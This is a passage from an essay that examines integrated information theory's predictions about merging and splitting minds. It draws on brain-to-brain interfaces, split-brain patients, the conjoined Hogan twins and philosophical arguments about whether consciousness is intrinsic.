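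The objection is strongest against the first stage. Christof would see what Hans sees only if a neuron that responds to, say, a vertical edge in the upper left of Hans's visual field were connected to a neuron with much the same role in Christof. A rough match is possible in the early visual areas, since they map the visual field in a similar order in everyone. In later areas, where neurons respond to faces or familiar places, the arrangement depends much more on what each person has learned. Christof might get flashes and patches at first and then learn to interpret some of them, as deaf adults learn to interpret the signals from a cochlear implant, but this would fall well short of seeing what Hans sees.

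The objection has less force against the second stage, at least if IIT is true. Φ depends on how much difference the fibres make to the neurons at either end, and a fibre that goes to the wrong neuron can still make a difference there. A badly matched bridge could therefore in principle produce one subject. Its experience would depend on the combined causes and effects, and might be unlike anything Hans or Christof had ever experienced. Koch's picture of a mind that looks calmly out of four eyes assumes both that the minds merge and that the fibres are well matched.

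The lack of partners still makes merger harder. Koch told Busstra that a neuron in a mammalian brain may receive input from 50,000 others. One more input from a wire will seldom determine whether the neuron fires, so cutting the wire will make almost no difference. A natural fibre branches and reaches many neurons, often in a region whose activity is already related to its own. To contribute as much, an artificial fibre would have to drive its targets strongly. Driving millions of neurons this way, with signals unrelated to their activity, might disrupt both brains before it joined them. Nobody has tried this, so both the risk and the merger are speculative.

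### What present links between brains can carry

Researchers have already linked people's brains through machines outside the skull. A system called BrainNet, which Scientific American's *Scientists Demonstrate Direct Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans* appears to describe, converted electrical activity from two people's brains into magnetic signals for a third. According to Communications of the ACM, five teams of three played a game in which blocks fall towards a line of tiles. Two members of each team could see the whole screen and sent a "yes" or "no" about whether to flip the block. The third, in another room, could see the block but not the line, and had to act on their answers. The receivers made the right move 81.25 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

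If both answers were equally likely and equally prone to error, that success rate corresponds to about 0.3 bits of information per decision. The direction of the link is a bigger obstacle to merger than this low rate. The signals described ran from the senders to the receiver, and under the current theory a one-way connection integrates nothing, however much information it carries. The two senders were not linked to each other. By IIT's criteria, the three people using BrainNet therefore remained separate subjects.

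Experiments with monkeys used implanted electrodes but came no closer to a bridge. Gay reports in *Brain New World* that in 2015 a Duke University group led by Miguel Nicolelis used computers to pool the brain activity of several monkeys, which together moved a virtual arm to targets on a screen. Pooling activity to control an arm does not require signals from each brain to alter the neurons of the others directly, as a merger in Koch's sense would.

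Implants for one person can now record from far more places at once, but still from far fewer than the callosum has fibres. Neuralink's first human implant has 1,024 electrodes. A chip that Columbia University researchers and their colleagues described in 2025 has 65,536 electrodes and records through 1,024 channels at a time. A bridge with one channel for each of Koch's 200 million fibres would need about 195,000 times as many channels as either device. Koch asked Busstra to think of Neuralink "fifty years from now". To get from 1,024 channels to 200 million in that time, the count would have to double roughly every three years.

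A bridge between two people may need far fewer fibres than a full callosum. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports evidence that a small intact section of a patient's callosum can keep the two hemispheres fully integrated. If one per cent of the fibres were enough between two people, the requirement would fall to two million, or about two thousand of today's implants. But the patient's surviving fibres are natural ones, in a brain that has used them all its life. An electrode is a poor substitute for a fibre because it may pick up several nearby neurons or none, and its current tends to excite many neurons around it. Signals also have to travel both ways, so a bridge would need to record and stimulate at each end, and the number of recording channels therefore understates the engineering that remains.

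## One brain whose connecting fibres are weakened or cut

Nobody has joined two human brains with nerve fibres, but surgeons have cut the fibres between the two hemispheres of a single brain since the early 1940s. They do it for severe epilepsy when other treatments fail, so that a seizure starting in one hemisphere cannot spread to the other through the corpus callosum. If one subject replaces two when enough fibres join two brains, two subjects should replace one when a surgeon cuts enough of the fibres between the hemispheres. The only surgical evidence on a merger comes from people who have had this operation, which is the reverse of a merger.

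### How one experience would split into two

Tononi and Koch expect that, as the callosum weakens, one conscious subject will suddenly split into two when the Φ of the whole brain falls below that of each hemisphere alone. Only one of the two resulting subjects would have the hemisphere that controls speech.

The change from one subject to two would be abrupt, as the scores invented earlier for Hans and Christof illustrate. A single hemisphere scores 8 and a whole brain scores 10. As the fibres weaken, the whole brain's score drops to 9 and then to 8.1, but it is still the highest, so there is still one subject. When it reaches 7.9, each hemisphere scores higher than the whole brain, so there are two subjects.

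Real hemispheres are unlikely to have equal scores, so the split probably comes a little earlier than Tononi and Koch's wording implies. Suppose the left scores 8 and the right scores 7. When the whole brain's score falls to 7.5, it is still higher than the right hemisphere's, but the left now outscores the whole and excludes it. The search for complexes then continues among the remaining neurons, and the right hemisphere becomes a second subject. Koch's more recent wording fits this. In an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), a symposium on split-brain patients, he expects the mind to divide when the whole's Φ dips below that of either hemisphere.

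It is not obvious that anyone would notice the critical loss. Almost the same signals cross the callosum just before and just after it, so the person's words and movements should be almost the same too. Yet according to IIT, all the neurons of the right hemisphere have just stopped being part of the speaking subject, including those that map the left half of the visual field. If Koch is right that experience depends on the map-like areas at the back of the cortex, half of the speaker's visual space would suddenly disappear while the speaker went on describing all of it.

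A person's behaviour could also change suddenly while the number of subjects stayed the same, because networks of neurons can tip abruptly from one pattern of activity to another when a connection weakens slightly. So neither a sudden change in performance nor a smooth decline would show whether the prediction is true.

Koch's 2026 abstract describes a surgeon cutting through the callosum until the loss of a few axons divides one mind in two. But surgeons normally operate under general anaesthesia, when, according to IIT, the cortex no longer supports much of an experience, so there would be no single mind to divide. The patient would fall asleep as one subject and wake up as two. Researchers could compare the patient before and after the operation, but they could not observe the split.

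### What patients can do after a complete cut

Most split-brain experiments depend on how the brain is wired to the eyes and hands. The right hemisphere receives input from the left half of the visual field and controls the left hand, and the left hemisphere does the same for the right side. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. An experimenter asks the patient to look at a central point and briefly shows something to one side of it, so that the information reaches only one hemisphere.

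Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga began this work at Caltech in the 1960s. Their patients could name an object that appeared on the right. When it appeared on the left, they typically said they had seen nothing, but could pick it out with the left hand. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who sees "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient says "dog", draws a fire with the left hand, and never reports a hot dog. A patient known as Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, and could not explain why.

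Outside the laboratory, these patients behave much as they did before. Koch writes that their IQ is unchanged and that they do not report a smaller visual field, although he thinks each of the two minds has only half of the original field. A mind with half a visual field might not miss the other half, just as nobody notices a gap behind their head. Still, one would naturally expect a speaker who had lost half of the visible world to report the loss.

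*Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers with differing views, mentions another reason to doubt that the operation leaves a patient with two minds. If each hemisphere has a mind afterwards, it seems that each must have had one before, and that the callosum merely connected them. If IIT's exclusion rule is correct, the theory has a reply, because neither hemisphere was a subject before the operation and the cut created both.

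A group led by Yair Pinto posed a more direct challenge. The older observations were qualitative, so they could not show whether the separation was absolute or merely large (Oxford University Press blog, 2017). If two independent minds each controlled one hand, the left hand should do better with things on the left, and the right hand and the voice with things on the right. Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, looked for this pattern in two patients whose complete cuts they had confirmed with scans.

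Both patients could tell when something appeared anywhere in the visual field, and they recognised its location, orientation and identity well above chance. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or the voice, even on the trials where they were most confident, which the researchers took to be trials of conscious perception. But the patients could not compare two things on opposite sides of the midline. Pinto and his colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two perceivers. De Haan, a co-author, was more careful in his abstract for the 2026 symposium, writing that the cut "does not necessarily create" two agents.

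According to de Haan and colleagues, every patient tested by 2020 could detect and locate stimuli across the whole visual field. Most could not compare shapes across the midline, but they could judge whether two tilted lines on opposite sides would meet if extended, and whether two flashing dots looked like one moving dot. The review gives three compatible explanations of what remains unified. Signals may cross through pathways below the cortex, which the surgeon leaves intact. Each hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side. The hemispheres may also cue each other through small movements of the eyes or face. In one experiment, a patient guessed aloud a digit that had appeared on the left, while his left hand pointed up or down to correct each guess until he named the right digit.

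On any of these explanations, two subjects could produce one coherent set of responses. The review concludes that the evidence does not settle whether such patients have one mind or two, and some of its contributors would also consider an answer in between, in which two subjects share some experiences. It warns that if consciousness stays whole after the cut, IIT may be in serious trouble. A defender of IIT could answer that the pathways below the cortex are enough to keep the brain a single whole. But those pathways would then have to give the whole brain a higher score than one densely connected hemisphere, so the answer is weak without a calculation showing that they do.

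It is also unclear how far Pinto's findings generalise. At the 2026 symposium, Michael Miller reported that patients from a new German group with complete cuts had done a computer version of Pinto's task while an eye tracker monitored their gaze. He found no sign of unified control. One difference between the groups is the time since surgery. Both of Pinto's patients had their surgery decades before the tests, as Discover notes, and Pinto's team accepted that their brains might have found new ways to exchange information. People born without a callosum often show none of the classic deficits, according to Bekir and colleagues, so brains can sometimes manage without it. Pinto's patients may have had two minds that later became one, or they may still have two that have become very good at working together.

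### A patient with one centimetre left

The new German group includes a man known as BT, whose surgeon meant to cut the whole callosum but, Fernandez reports, stopped because an artery was becoming congested. This left about one centimetre of fibres in the splenium, the rearmost part of the callosum. Anatomists associate the splenium with vision and the parts further forward with touch, so Bekir and colleagues expected BT to pass the visual tests and fail the rest. They compared him with three patients whose callosum had been cut completely.

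| Test (correct answers out of trials) | BT, splenium left | NR, complete cut | TJ, complete cut | LJ, complete cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fingers shown on the right | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | not available |
| Counting fingers shown on the left | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | not available |
| Showing on the same hand where a touch was | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Showing it on the other hand | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
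| Naming an object in the right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Naming an object in the left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |

BT did as well when information had to cross between the hemispheres as when it did not, in both touch and vision. The patients with complete cuts mostly failed when it had to cross. There were few trials, partly because the experimenters stopped some tests early to spare the patients frustration. NR named three out of five objects placed in his left hand, which counts as a failure only because it fell just short of statistical significance. TJ had a single trial on that test because she insisted that she felt nothing in her left hand, although she had no trouble using that hand to locate touches on it.

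The comparison also confounds the amount of remaining callosum with the time since surgery. Bekir and colleagues first tested BT almost six years after his operation, but saw the other three after 6, 26 and 34 months. Earlier patients with only the splenium left had more trouble than BT, but some of them were tested within six months of surgery, and another, JKN, may have had a smaller remnant. Bekir and colleagues suggest there may be a threshold below which too few fibres remain for the brain to reorganise itself around them. This would be a threshold for recovery over months or years, whereas Tononi and Koch's concerns how many subjects exist at a particular moment, and a brain could have either threshold without the other.

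Santander, Bekir and colleagues studied the same question with brain imaging in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*. They measured functional connectivity, which is how closely the activity of two regions rises and falls together. According to an earlier abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, they scanned two patients with partial cuts and three with complete cuts at rest, at least a year after surgery, and compared them with 100 healthy adults. Complete cuts greatly reduced connectivity between the hemispheres, but partial cuts left it close to normal, even when only one centimetre of splenium remained. The Cologne members of the team conclude in CRC 1451's *Project B06* (2025) that the remaining fibres do not strictly correspond to the functions that survive.

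Functional connectivity is a correlation, which a shared input could produce without uniting the two hemispheres. A shared input probably does not fully explain BT's case, because patients with complete cuts have the same deeper pathways and lost most of the correlation. Simulations described in a 2025 Cognitive Neuroscience Society abstract support this. When researchers removed the callosum from models of healthy brains, the connections below the cortex could not support normal activity across the hemispheres. BT's remaining fibres therefore probably carry the signals that keep activity in his hemispheres correlated. But nobody has measured how much these fibres affect the neurons at either end, which determines whether the whole brain still scores higher than each half.

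Koch nevertheless treats these patients as evidence for the sudden split. He writes in his 2026 abstract that BT "retains a single mind", and that this fits his view that experience depends on the back of the cortex, which the splenium connects. This argument is hard to reconcile with his own account of brain bridging, in which information crosses a few wires while Hans and Christof remain separate subjects. BT's ability to name what is in his left hand therefore cannot show that he has one mind, because his brain could contain two subjects with an unusually good connection between them.

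BT's results also do not show that the position of the remaining fibres is what matters. Showing that would require comparing him with someone who had a similar remnant at the front, and Miller lists that case as an open question.

BT's case also does not show that the change from two minds to one happens all at once. The results come from people at only two points, a complete cut or a cut that left about a centimetre, and a smooth curve that rises steeply and then levels off would produce the same pattern. Suppose one per cent of the callosum allowed half of the answers to cross correctly, and ten per cent allowed 91 per cent. A patient with ten per cent left would then get ten touches out of ten right nearly four times in ten, even without lucky guesses, and could easily look the same in a short bedside test as someone with an intact callosum.

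### Watching the change as it happens

Studying staged surgery would be the easiest improvement. Some surgeons cut the callosum in two operations, the first of which usually leaves more than the splenium intact. Researchers could give the same patient the same tests before the first operation, between the two, and repeatedly after the second, so that differences between people wouldn't affect the comparison. Miller's team has started to follow patients over time, and he suspects that most of the reorganisation happens within a year. However, staged surgery provides only one intermediate point, and the brain has weeks or months to adapt between operations.

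A temporary block would leave no time for that. *A causal role for the posterior corpus callosum in bimanual coordination* reports an animal experiment on the fibres linking an area that plans reaching movements to its counterpart in the other hemisphere. Researchers traced these fibres, found that they all ran through the splenium, and blocked them with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. When the animals used both hands, activity in the two areas became less coordinated, and the hands' movements towards a shared target were less synchronised. But when each hand had a different target, the animals started moving sooner and made fewer errors. A weaker link between hemispheres can therefore improve some kinds of performance while impairing others, so a single test score could easily mislead someone looking for a split.

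Lidocaine is hard to apply in fine steps, and a dose that blocks some fibres may leave others untouched. Cooling offers better control, because nerve fibres conduct less reliably as their temperature drops and recover when they warm up. A surgeon could in principle place a cooling probe against the callosum of a patient already due to have it cut, and wake the patient for part of the operation, as surgeons sometimes do to map speech areas. The experimenters would lower the temperature a little at a time and test at each step whether the patient could compare shapes across the midline. They would also stimulate one hemisphere and record how strongly the other responded.

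The patient's accuracy would show whether behaviour changed smoothly. The responses to stimulation would roughly indicate how much the callosum still contributed, which is closer to what IIT is about. Warming the callosum again would provide a further check, because neural activity that tips suddenly from one pattern to another often tips back at a different point, since the network tends to stay in its current pattern. The crossover in Φ depends on the connections and the present state, regardless of what happened before. A jump at a clearly different temperature during warming would therefore look more like ordinary network dynamics than a change in which system has the highest Φ, although the two could happen together.

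Graded general anaesthesia would be a poorer test because it weakens connections throughout the cortex. Each hemisphere's score would fall along with the whole brain's, and experience might fade before it split. Anaesthetising one entire hemisphere, as the Wada test does before epilepsy surgery, removes one of the two possible subjects without weakening the connection between them. A drug would have to act on the callosum alone to test the prediction.

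De Haan and colleagues propose a way to look for two subjects without relying on the hands or voice. The patient silently chooses one of four options and indicates it by imagining a particular kind of scene, while a scanner reads the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres chose independently, they would agree about a quarter of the time, or on ten questions out of forty. If there were only one chooser, the two readings would nearly always match, apart from errors in reading the scans. Repeating this while cooling the callosum would show whether the hemispheres' choices became independent gradually or suddenly. The rate of agreement still would not directly count subjects, because two subjects with a good connection could agree on most choices, as BT's hemispheres might.

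Because cooling the callosum is reversible, it could provide a kind of evidence that permanent surgery cannot. Once the callosum had warmed up, the patient could describe the cold period with access to both hemispheres' memories again. The patient might remember seeing a key on one side and a cup on the other without ever having seen them together. That would be some evidence of two experiences, though a single subject might also have seen both and failed to connect them.

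## Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins whose brains are joined

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in October 2006, are joined at the head, and a band of tissue runs from one girl's thalamus to the other's. This connection formed before birth; nobody has connected two people's brains by surgery. The thalamus, deep in the brain, relays signals to the cortex from every sense except smell. The twins' neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane, calls the band a thalamic bridge. In Vancouver Magazine's *What does the future hold for the Twins Who Share a Brain?* (2011), he explains that the two brains are otherwise physically separate, though they fit together like the teeth of a zipper.

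Twins joined at the head are very rare, and a link like the one between the Hogans' brains is rarer still. CBS News' *Twins conjoined at the head are separated in 25-hour surgery* describes another pair, whose brains were fused in only a few small areas and whom surgeons in St. Louis separated in February 2026. A surgeon who advised on the Hogans thought separating them would have meant splitting the thalami and might have killed them.

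The twins are the closest real case to Koch's thought experiment, in which a few wires join his visual cortex to Busstra's. Benzon's objection that strangers' neurons have no matching partners hardly applies to the twins, because their brains have developed with the link from the start.

### What each twin perceives and controls

Because no peer-reviewed report on the twins was available, the philosopher Tom Cochrane compiled the evidence in *A Case of Shared Consciousness* (2020) from television documentaries and newspaper articles. He warns that documentary makers choose incidents for their entertainment value. His most detailed written source is *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (Dominus, 2011), a journalist's account of five days with the family when the girls were four.

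| What passes between them | What the reports describe | Who attests it |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | Tatiana sees through both of Krista's eyes, Krista through one of Tatiana's | Their mother, relaying hospital tests; a documentary |
| Touch | Each can tell when and where someone touches the other | Family; Dominus saw it herself |
| Taste | Tatiana almost gags when Krista eats a pickle | Family and the twins |
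| Pain | Both cry when one is hurt, and both claimed the same headache | Documentary footage |
| Movement | Tatiana can move Krista's right arm, and Krista can move Tatiana's left leg | A documentary, partly from brain scans |
| Emotion | Neither is angry or happy without the other | Their mother |
| Silent speech | They talk to each other in their heads | Family and the twins |

Even the best-known anecdote comes in two versions. Tom Cochrane writes that Tatiana enjoys ketchup and Krista tries to stop her eating it. Dominus writes that Krista enjoys it and Tatiana tries to stop her, and the girls themselves say the same in the Maclean's profile *'God made it so they would never have to be alone'*.

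The best evidence that the twins share sensations is for sight. When they were two, their neurosurgeon covered Krista's eyes, put electrodes on her scalp and flashed a strobe light at Tatiana. He recorded a strong response over the back of Krista's head, where the visual cortex lies, and got the same result with the girls' roles reversed. He did not publish the test. Scalp electrodes locate activity poorly, and with the two brains so close together, they might have picked up some of the other twin's response. In the Maclean's article *A piece of their mind* he concludes only that one twin "might be seeing what the other one is seeing". Doctors tested the girls again in June 2011. According to *Tatiana and Krista go to school* (Maclean's, 2011), they gave the results to the family, and the claim about which twin sees through which eyes is the mother's summary.

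The behavioural evidence is striking but informal. Their neurologist, Juliette Hukin, once put a toy turkey where only Tatiana could see it and asked Krista what it was. Krista said, "Robin?" Dominus heard one girl name toys that only the other could see, but she also saw such attempts fail, and the family says that "tuning in" tires the twins. The neuroscientist David Carmel suggested to her that one twin might feel tiny movements in the other and guess from those. This should be taken seriously, because split-brain patients can cue themselves in much the same way. Small movements could hardly convey which of a hundred pictures one twin was looking at, so a few dozen trials with randomly chosen pictures would largely settle the matter, but nobody has published such a test.

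### One subject or two

Everyone who knows the twins treats them as two people. They have different tastes and tempers, and they fight, though each blow hurts them both. But their use of "I" is inconsistent. At four, Krista said that she had two pieces of paper when each girl had one, and Tatiana agreed. On another day, each of them said, "I am just me."

Tom Cochrane points out that none of this strictly rules out a single subject, since people with dissociative identity disorder arguably have several personalities within one stream of experience. He relies more on the sense of agency. If only the girl who calls herself Krista can move Krista's left leg, she presumably has a feeling of control that her sister lacks.

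A documentary shows one twin sleeping while the other is awake. Before the 2011 tests, a mild sedative made Tatiana drowsy and Krista lively. When Tatiana had a major seizure in 2015, Krista could no longer feel her and cried out that her sister was dead. These episodes suggest that each brain can support experience when the other supports little or none. They do not establish how many subjects there are when both twins are awake, just as a patient's ability to speak while one hemisphere is asleep does not show that the two hemispheres normally have separate minds.

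### Sharing an experience or having a copy of it

If Krista and Tatiana are two subjects, then when someone strokes Krista's cheek and both girls feel it, there may be two experiences, one for each twin, or a single experience that both have. Two experiences could arise if signals split in Krista's thalamus before any experience occurs and go on to both cortices, or if Krista's finished experience causes a similar one in Tatiana. In both cases the twins' experiences are separate, even if exactly alike, and either girl could in principle have had hers without the other having one.

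On the partial unity view, the stroking produces one experience that both twins have, though each also has experiences the other lacks. Krista feels the stroke together with control over her left arm, and Tatiana feels the same stroke together with control over her right arm, but nobody feels control over both arms together. So two experiences could each be felt together with a third without being felt together with each other. Philosophers first developed this idea for split-brain patients. Tom Cochrane calls the twins' case "shared consciousness" because it involves two people, but its structure is the same.

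Luke Roelofs and Barbara Montero also take the twins to share experiences. Montero uses them to defend panpsychism, the view that even the simplest physical things have some form of experience. Critics of panpsychism ask how small minds could combine into a larger one. If two subjects could share an experience, the boundaries between minds would be less strict than these critics assume. But as Tom Cochrane observes, none of these philosophers has established that the twins share experiences, and he thinks no practical test could. Matching reports and matching brain activity are compatible with one shared experience or with a separate copy in each twin. In principle, researchers could try to change what a pain is like for one twin without changing it for the other. If they succeeded, each twin would have her own copy, but nobody can control neurons that precisely.

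He therefore argues from how brains work. Neuroscientists have found no single place where the brain assembles a finished experience, and damage to a particular area removes a particular aspect of what someone perceives. He infers that each aspect becomes conscious where the brain processes it, and that the brain does not usually copy it elsewhere. Pain suits this argument best because the brain does much of its pain processing in or before the thalamus. If Tatiana feels an injury to Krista's arm, she must be drawing on processing in Krista's brain, and if the conscious pain is located there, the girls share a single pain. Each girl's cortex could still add something separate, such as a sense of exactly where it hurts.

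The argument depends mostly on the step from processing to experience. The fact that Krista's thalamus helps produce a pain in Tatiana does not show that the pain is in Krista's thalamus, just as the retina's contribution to sight does not show that seeing happens in the eye. Tom Cochrane expects this objection and replies that damaging or stimulating the thalamus alters pain directly. But damage to an early stage of processing would alter pain wherever the pain occurs.

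The evidence suggests that one twin receives a copy of the other's visual signals. The neurosurgeon thinks that signals from one girl's eyes divide at her thalamus and go to both her own visual cortex and her sister's. If his strobe test was sound, it recorded this crossing, with Krista's visual cortex responding to a light flashed in Tatiana's eyes.

### How the rest of an experience may affect its parts

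The main philosophical objection to partial unity is that an experience depends on its context. Hedda Hassel Mørch (2025), in *Why Consciousness Can't Overlap*, sets out a version by Pierfrancesco Basile. Basile argues that coffee in Naples does not taste quite the same as coffee in Edinburgh, because everything else a person experiences at the time affects the taste. A taste is nothing more than how it tastes, so a different taste is a different experience. Krista and Tatiana each have some feelings that the other lacks, so the context of their experiences is never exactly the same. Any experience they seem to share would therefore always differ slightly between them, and so would not be shared.

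Context often changes what people perceive. The same grey looks lighter or darker depending on the colours around it, and a single flash can look like two if the viewer feels two taps on the skin. Tom Cochrane accepts this but thinks context leaves some parts of an experience unchanged. He imagines that the twins hear the same D, one with an F sharp and the other with an F natural. The chords sound different, yet each girl can pick out the D. He concedes that one experience cannot appear in two conflicting ways, so on his view the twins can share only the parts that context does not alter.

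The reply works only if there is such a part, and picking out a D in both chords does not show that it sounds exactly the same in both. The twins' reactions raise the same difficulty. Krista enjoys pickles that almost make Tatiana gag. The girls can be having one taste only if Krista's pleasure and Tatiana's disgust are responses added to the flavour and do not change the flavour itself. When Tatiana landed on her buttock while sledging, Krista said that she felt it but it did not hurt. The girls could have shared a sensation of impact, but they could hardly have shared a pain unless a pain can fail to hurt.

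Mørch mentions a bolder answer from Roelofs and Philip Goff, that even if context affects every part of an experience, what one subject feels could also alter the shared part for the other. Tatiana's disgust would then change the flavour Krista tastes, although Krista feels no disgust. The proposal is coherent, but it gives up the natural assumption that the context of someone's experience includes only what she herself experiences.

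### The arrangements that integrated information theory permits

Under IIT, the simplest possibility is that there are two complexes, one in each girl's cortex. If the main complex lies mostly at the back of the cortex, as Albantakis and colleagues suspect, the thalami and the bridge are outside it. Signals from Krista's eyes would reach Tatiana's complex just as signals from Tatiana's own eyes do, and the state of Tatiana's own neurons would make her see what Krista sees. The headache both girls reported would be two headaches with a common cause.

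The twins' brains would form a single complex only if cutting the bridge did more damage to the pair than the weakest cut inside either brain does to that brain. Dominus reports that both girls have an unusually short corpus callosum. If the callosum is a brain's weak point, each twin's brain alone would score lower than usual, and the pair would need a lower score to form one complex. The bridge joins the thalami and not the cortices, but this does not rule out a merger. In one of Tononi's simulations, two modules with no direct connection formed one complex through a third module linked to both. However, the bridge is thin, which counts against a merger, and nobody has published a count of its fibres or of how many carry signals in each direction.

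A complex could also include parts of both brains and leave out the rest. In the example of Hans and Christof, a thick bundle between their right hemispheres united only those hemispheres, because each callosum was as weak as before. The twins' highest-scoring set might similarly consist of tissue on both sides of the bridge, while the rest of each brain formed its own complex. There would then be at least three subjects. If the neurons that account for pain were part of the complex that spanned both brains, that subject would feel the headache, and Krista and Tatiana would not, even though both would cry and say that their head hurt.

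IIT rules out the arrangement that Tom Cochrane, Roelofs and Montero favour, in which two subjects share an experience. In IIT 4.0, an experience is the cause-effect structure of one complex, and each thing in the experience is specified by some subset of the complex's units. If the twins shared one pain, the units that specify it would belong to two complexes at once, but the exclusion postulate forbids two complexes from having even one neuron in common. Adding fibres to the bridge could turn two subjects into one, but at no point would it give two subjects a shared experience. An exact tie between overlapping sets would not allow sharing either, since tied sets exclude each other.

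Even without exclusion, a neuron in both Krista's complex and Tatiana's would not contribute the same thing to both experiences. The theory is holistic in that only a neuron's causes and effects within a complex count towards the experience, and these would differ between the two complexes.

Tononi and Koch, however, say the borders of a complex can move from moment to moment, so a group of neurons near the bridge might belong to Krista's complex now and to Tatiana's a fraction of a second later. This might explain what the family calls tuning in, but ordinary shifts of attention would explain it as well.

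### Egnor's challenge and Koch's reply

In their 2025 debate, Koch proposed joining his brain to Egnor's. Egnor objected that the experiment had already taken place in the Hogan twins, who he said see through each other's eyes and remain two very different people. He had used their case to argue against materialism since at least Intelligent Design the Future's *What the Craniopagus Twins Tells Us about Mind and Brain* (2017). Drawing on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, he holds that movement, sensation, memory and emotion depend on the brain, whereas intellect and will are powers of an immaterial soul. He concludes that two people who share brain tissue can share perceptions but not thoughts, so if one twin studied calculus and the other philosophy, they would not both pass both exams.

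As far as anyone knows, Egnor is right about the exams. But a materialist would expect the same result, because learning calculus changes connections mostly in the cortex, and each twin has her own cortex. The evidence on learning is also thin. Mind Matters (2025) reports Egnor's claim that each girl must learn the alphabet for herself, but nobody has published a test in which one twin has a lesson the other cannot see or hear and both then answer questions about it.

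Testing the twins' claim that they converse silently would be a better way to look for shared thought. Tom Cochrane suggests asking them to agree in their heads on a number between one and a thousand and then say it aloud at the same moment. If they succeeded repeatedly, something more specific than a mood or a twinge would have passed between their brains. Egnor could still reply that what passed between them was the sound of inner speech, which he counts as sensation, and that each girl had to understand it for herself.

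Koch replied that the twins have a thalamic bridge but independent cortical hemispheres, and that joining their prefrontal cortices would give them a single intellect. He and Egnor therefore both expect the actual twins to have two intellects. They disagree about twins joined at the cortex, but no such twins have been found. The science-fiction writer Peter Watts also asks, in Scientific American's *Too Hard for Science?*, whether Krista and Tatiana would still be individuals if their connection ran through the neocortex.

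Koch did not cite any prediction that he or other supporters of IIT had made about the twins, whose distinct personalities had been public knowledge for well over a decade. But his reply fits his view that split-brain patients have two minds even though their deep pathways are intact. If he holds that view, he should expect deep pathways not to unite two people either. In Tononi's 2004 simulation, published before the twins were born, a shared input also did not unite the disconnected hemispheres. But the source of that input only sent signals out, whereas the bridge between the twins' brains seems to carry them both ways.

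These earlier commitments also make evidence from the twins unlikely to refute the theory. Nobody knows how strong a connection has to be for a merger, so if the girls had grown up with one set of opinions and one will, Koch could have concluded that a thalamic bridge is enough. The only observation he said he would expect is that the twins fall asleep at the same time. Dominus saw Krista fall asleep just an instant before Tatiana, but documentary footage of one twin asleep while the other is awake counts against a strict rule. Koch also wondered whether the girls have the same dreams, but did not offer an answer. If they do, the bridge might simply be carrying one girl's dream to the other.

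## Half a brain alone and the same half inside a whole brain

According to IIT, if the bridge between the Hogan twins were strong enough to give their joined brains the highest score, neither girl's own cortex would still be a subject, even if every neuron in it worked exactly as before. The same would be true of Hans and Christof once the engineers had added enough wires.

Many people would find this stranger than the merger itself, because whether someone is conscious seems to depend on their own state and not on their surroundings. Philosophers call a property intrinsic if a thing has it whatever else exists around it. Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, gives height as an example. Being the tallest person in the room is not intrinsic, since a taller person may walk in. Consciousness seems to be intrinsic, like height. Removing the oxygen from a room makes people unconscious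 only through its effect on their brains, and if it somehow had no such effect, they would stay conscious. Under the exclusion postulate, however, a system is conscious only if it has more Φ than anything that overlaps it, which makes consciousness more like being the tallest. The philosopher David Chalmers mentioned this objection in a footnote in 2016, and Mørch worked it out in detail.

### A duplicate with the same inputs

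The philosopher James Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, turns the objection into a "placement argument" about two physically identical systems. He uses a test for intrinsic properties. If a property is intrinsic, any exact physical duplicate of a thing that has it must have it too. A person's blood type passes this test, but their access to Wi-Fi does not, because a duplicate might be somewhere without a signal.

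1. Take a complex T, such as the conscious part of someone's cortex, and a part of it, S, which receives signals from the rest of T.
2. T is conscious because it has more Φ than any set that overlaps it. S overlaps T, so S is not conscious.
3. Now take S*, an exact physical duplicate of S that is not part of any brain. Simple devices stand in for the rest of T. Each one sends a fixed series of signals at the right moments, so S* receives exactly what S receives.
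4. Suppose that no set overlapping S* has more Φ than S* has. S* is then a complex, and it is conscious.
5. S and S* are physically identical and go through the same states, but only S* is conscious. According to IIT, then, consciousness is not intrinsic.

The supposition in the fourth step is easy to accept. The devices send signals to S* but receive none, and one-way connections integrate nothing. No set that includes a device can therefore score higher than S*. Some part of S* might score higher than the whole, but then the argument would apply to that part, which would be conscious in the duplicate and not in the original. Fallon and Blackmon (2021), in *IIT's Scientific Counter-Revolution*, make the same argument with five logic gates. Three of them, A, B and C, form a complex, so the pair AB is not conscious, but a copy of AB attached to a few independent units would be.

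Blackmon calls S a zombie, the philosophers' term for an unconscious physical duplicate of a conscious being. Philosophers usually ask only whether zombies are conceivable, but if IIT is true, they probably exist, because many small systems are likely to have a duplicate somewhere inside a larger complex. The term is a little misleading because S, unlike a traditional zombie, helps to support an experience (T's), though it has none of its own.

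The argument also has an odd consequence for self-knowledge. If S* knows that it is conscious and knows that IIT is true, it can infer that no larger system containing it has more Φ than it does. S would go through the same steps and reach a false conclusion.

### Christof with a recording in place of Hans

Suppose that the bridge between Hans and Christof has enough fibres for their four hemispheres to form one subject. The neurons that made up Christof's complex before the merger now correspond to S. An engineer then disconnects Hans and attaches a machine that sends down each fibre exactly the impulses that Hans's neurons would have sent. Christof's neurons fire as they would have, and his mouth says the same things. But the machine does not respond to Christof's neurons, so the connection is no longer two-way, and according to IIT Christof's cortex is a subject again until the engineer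 reconnects Hans.

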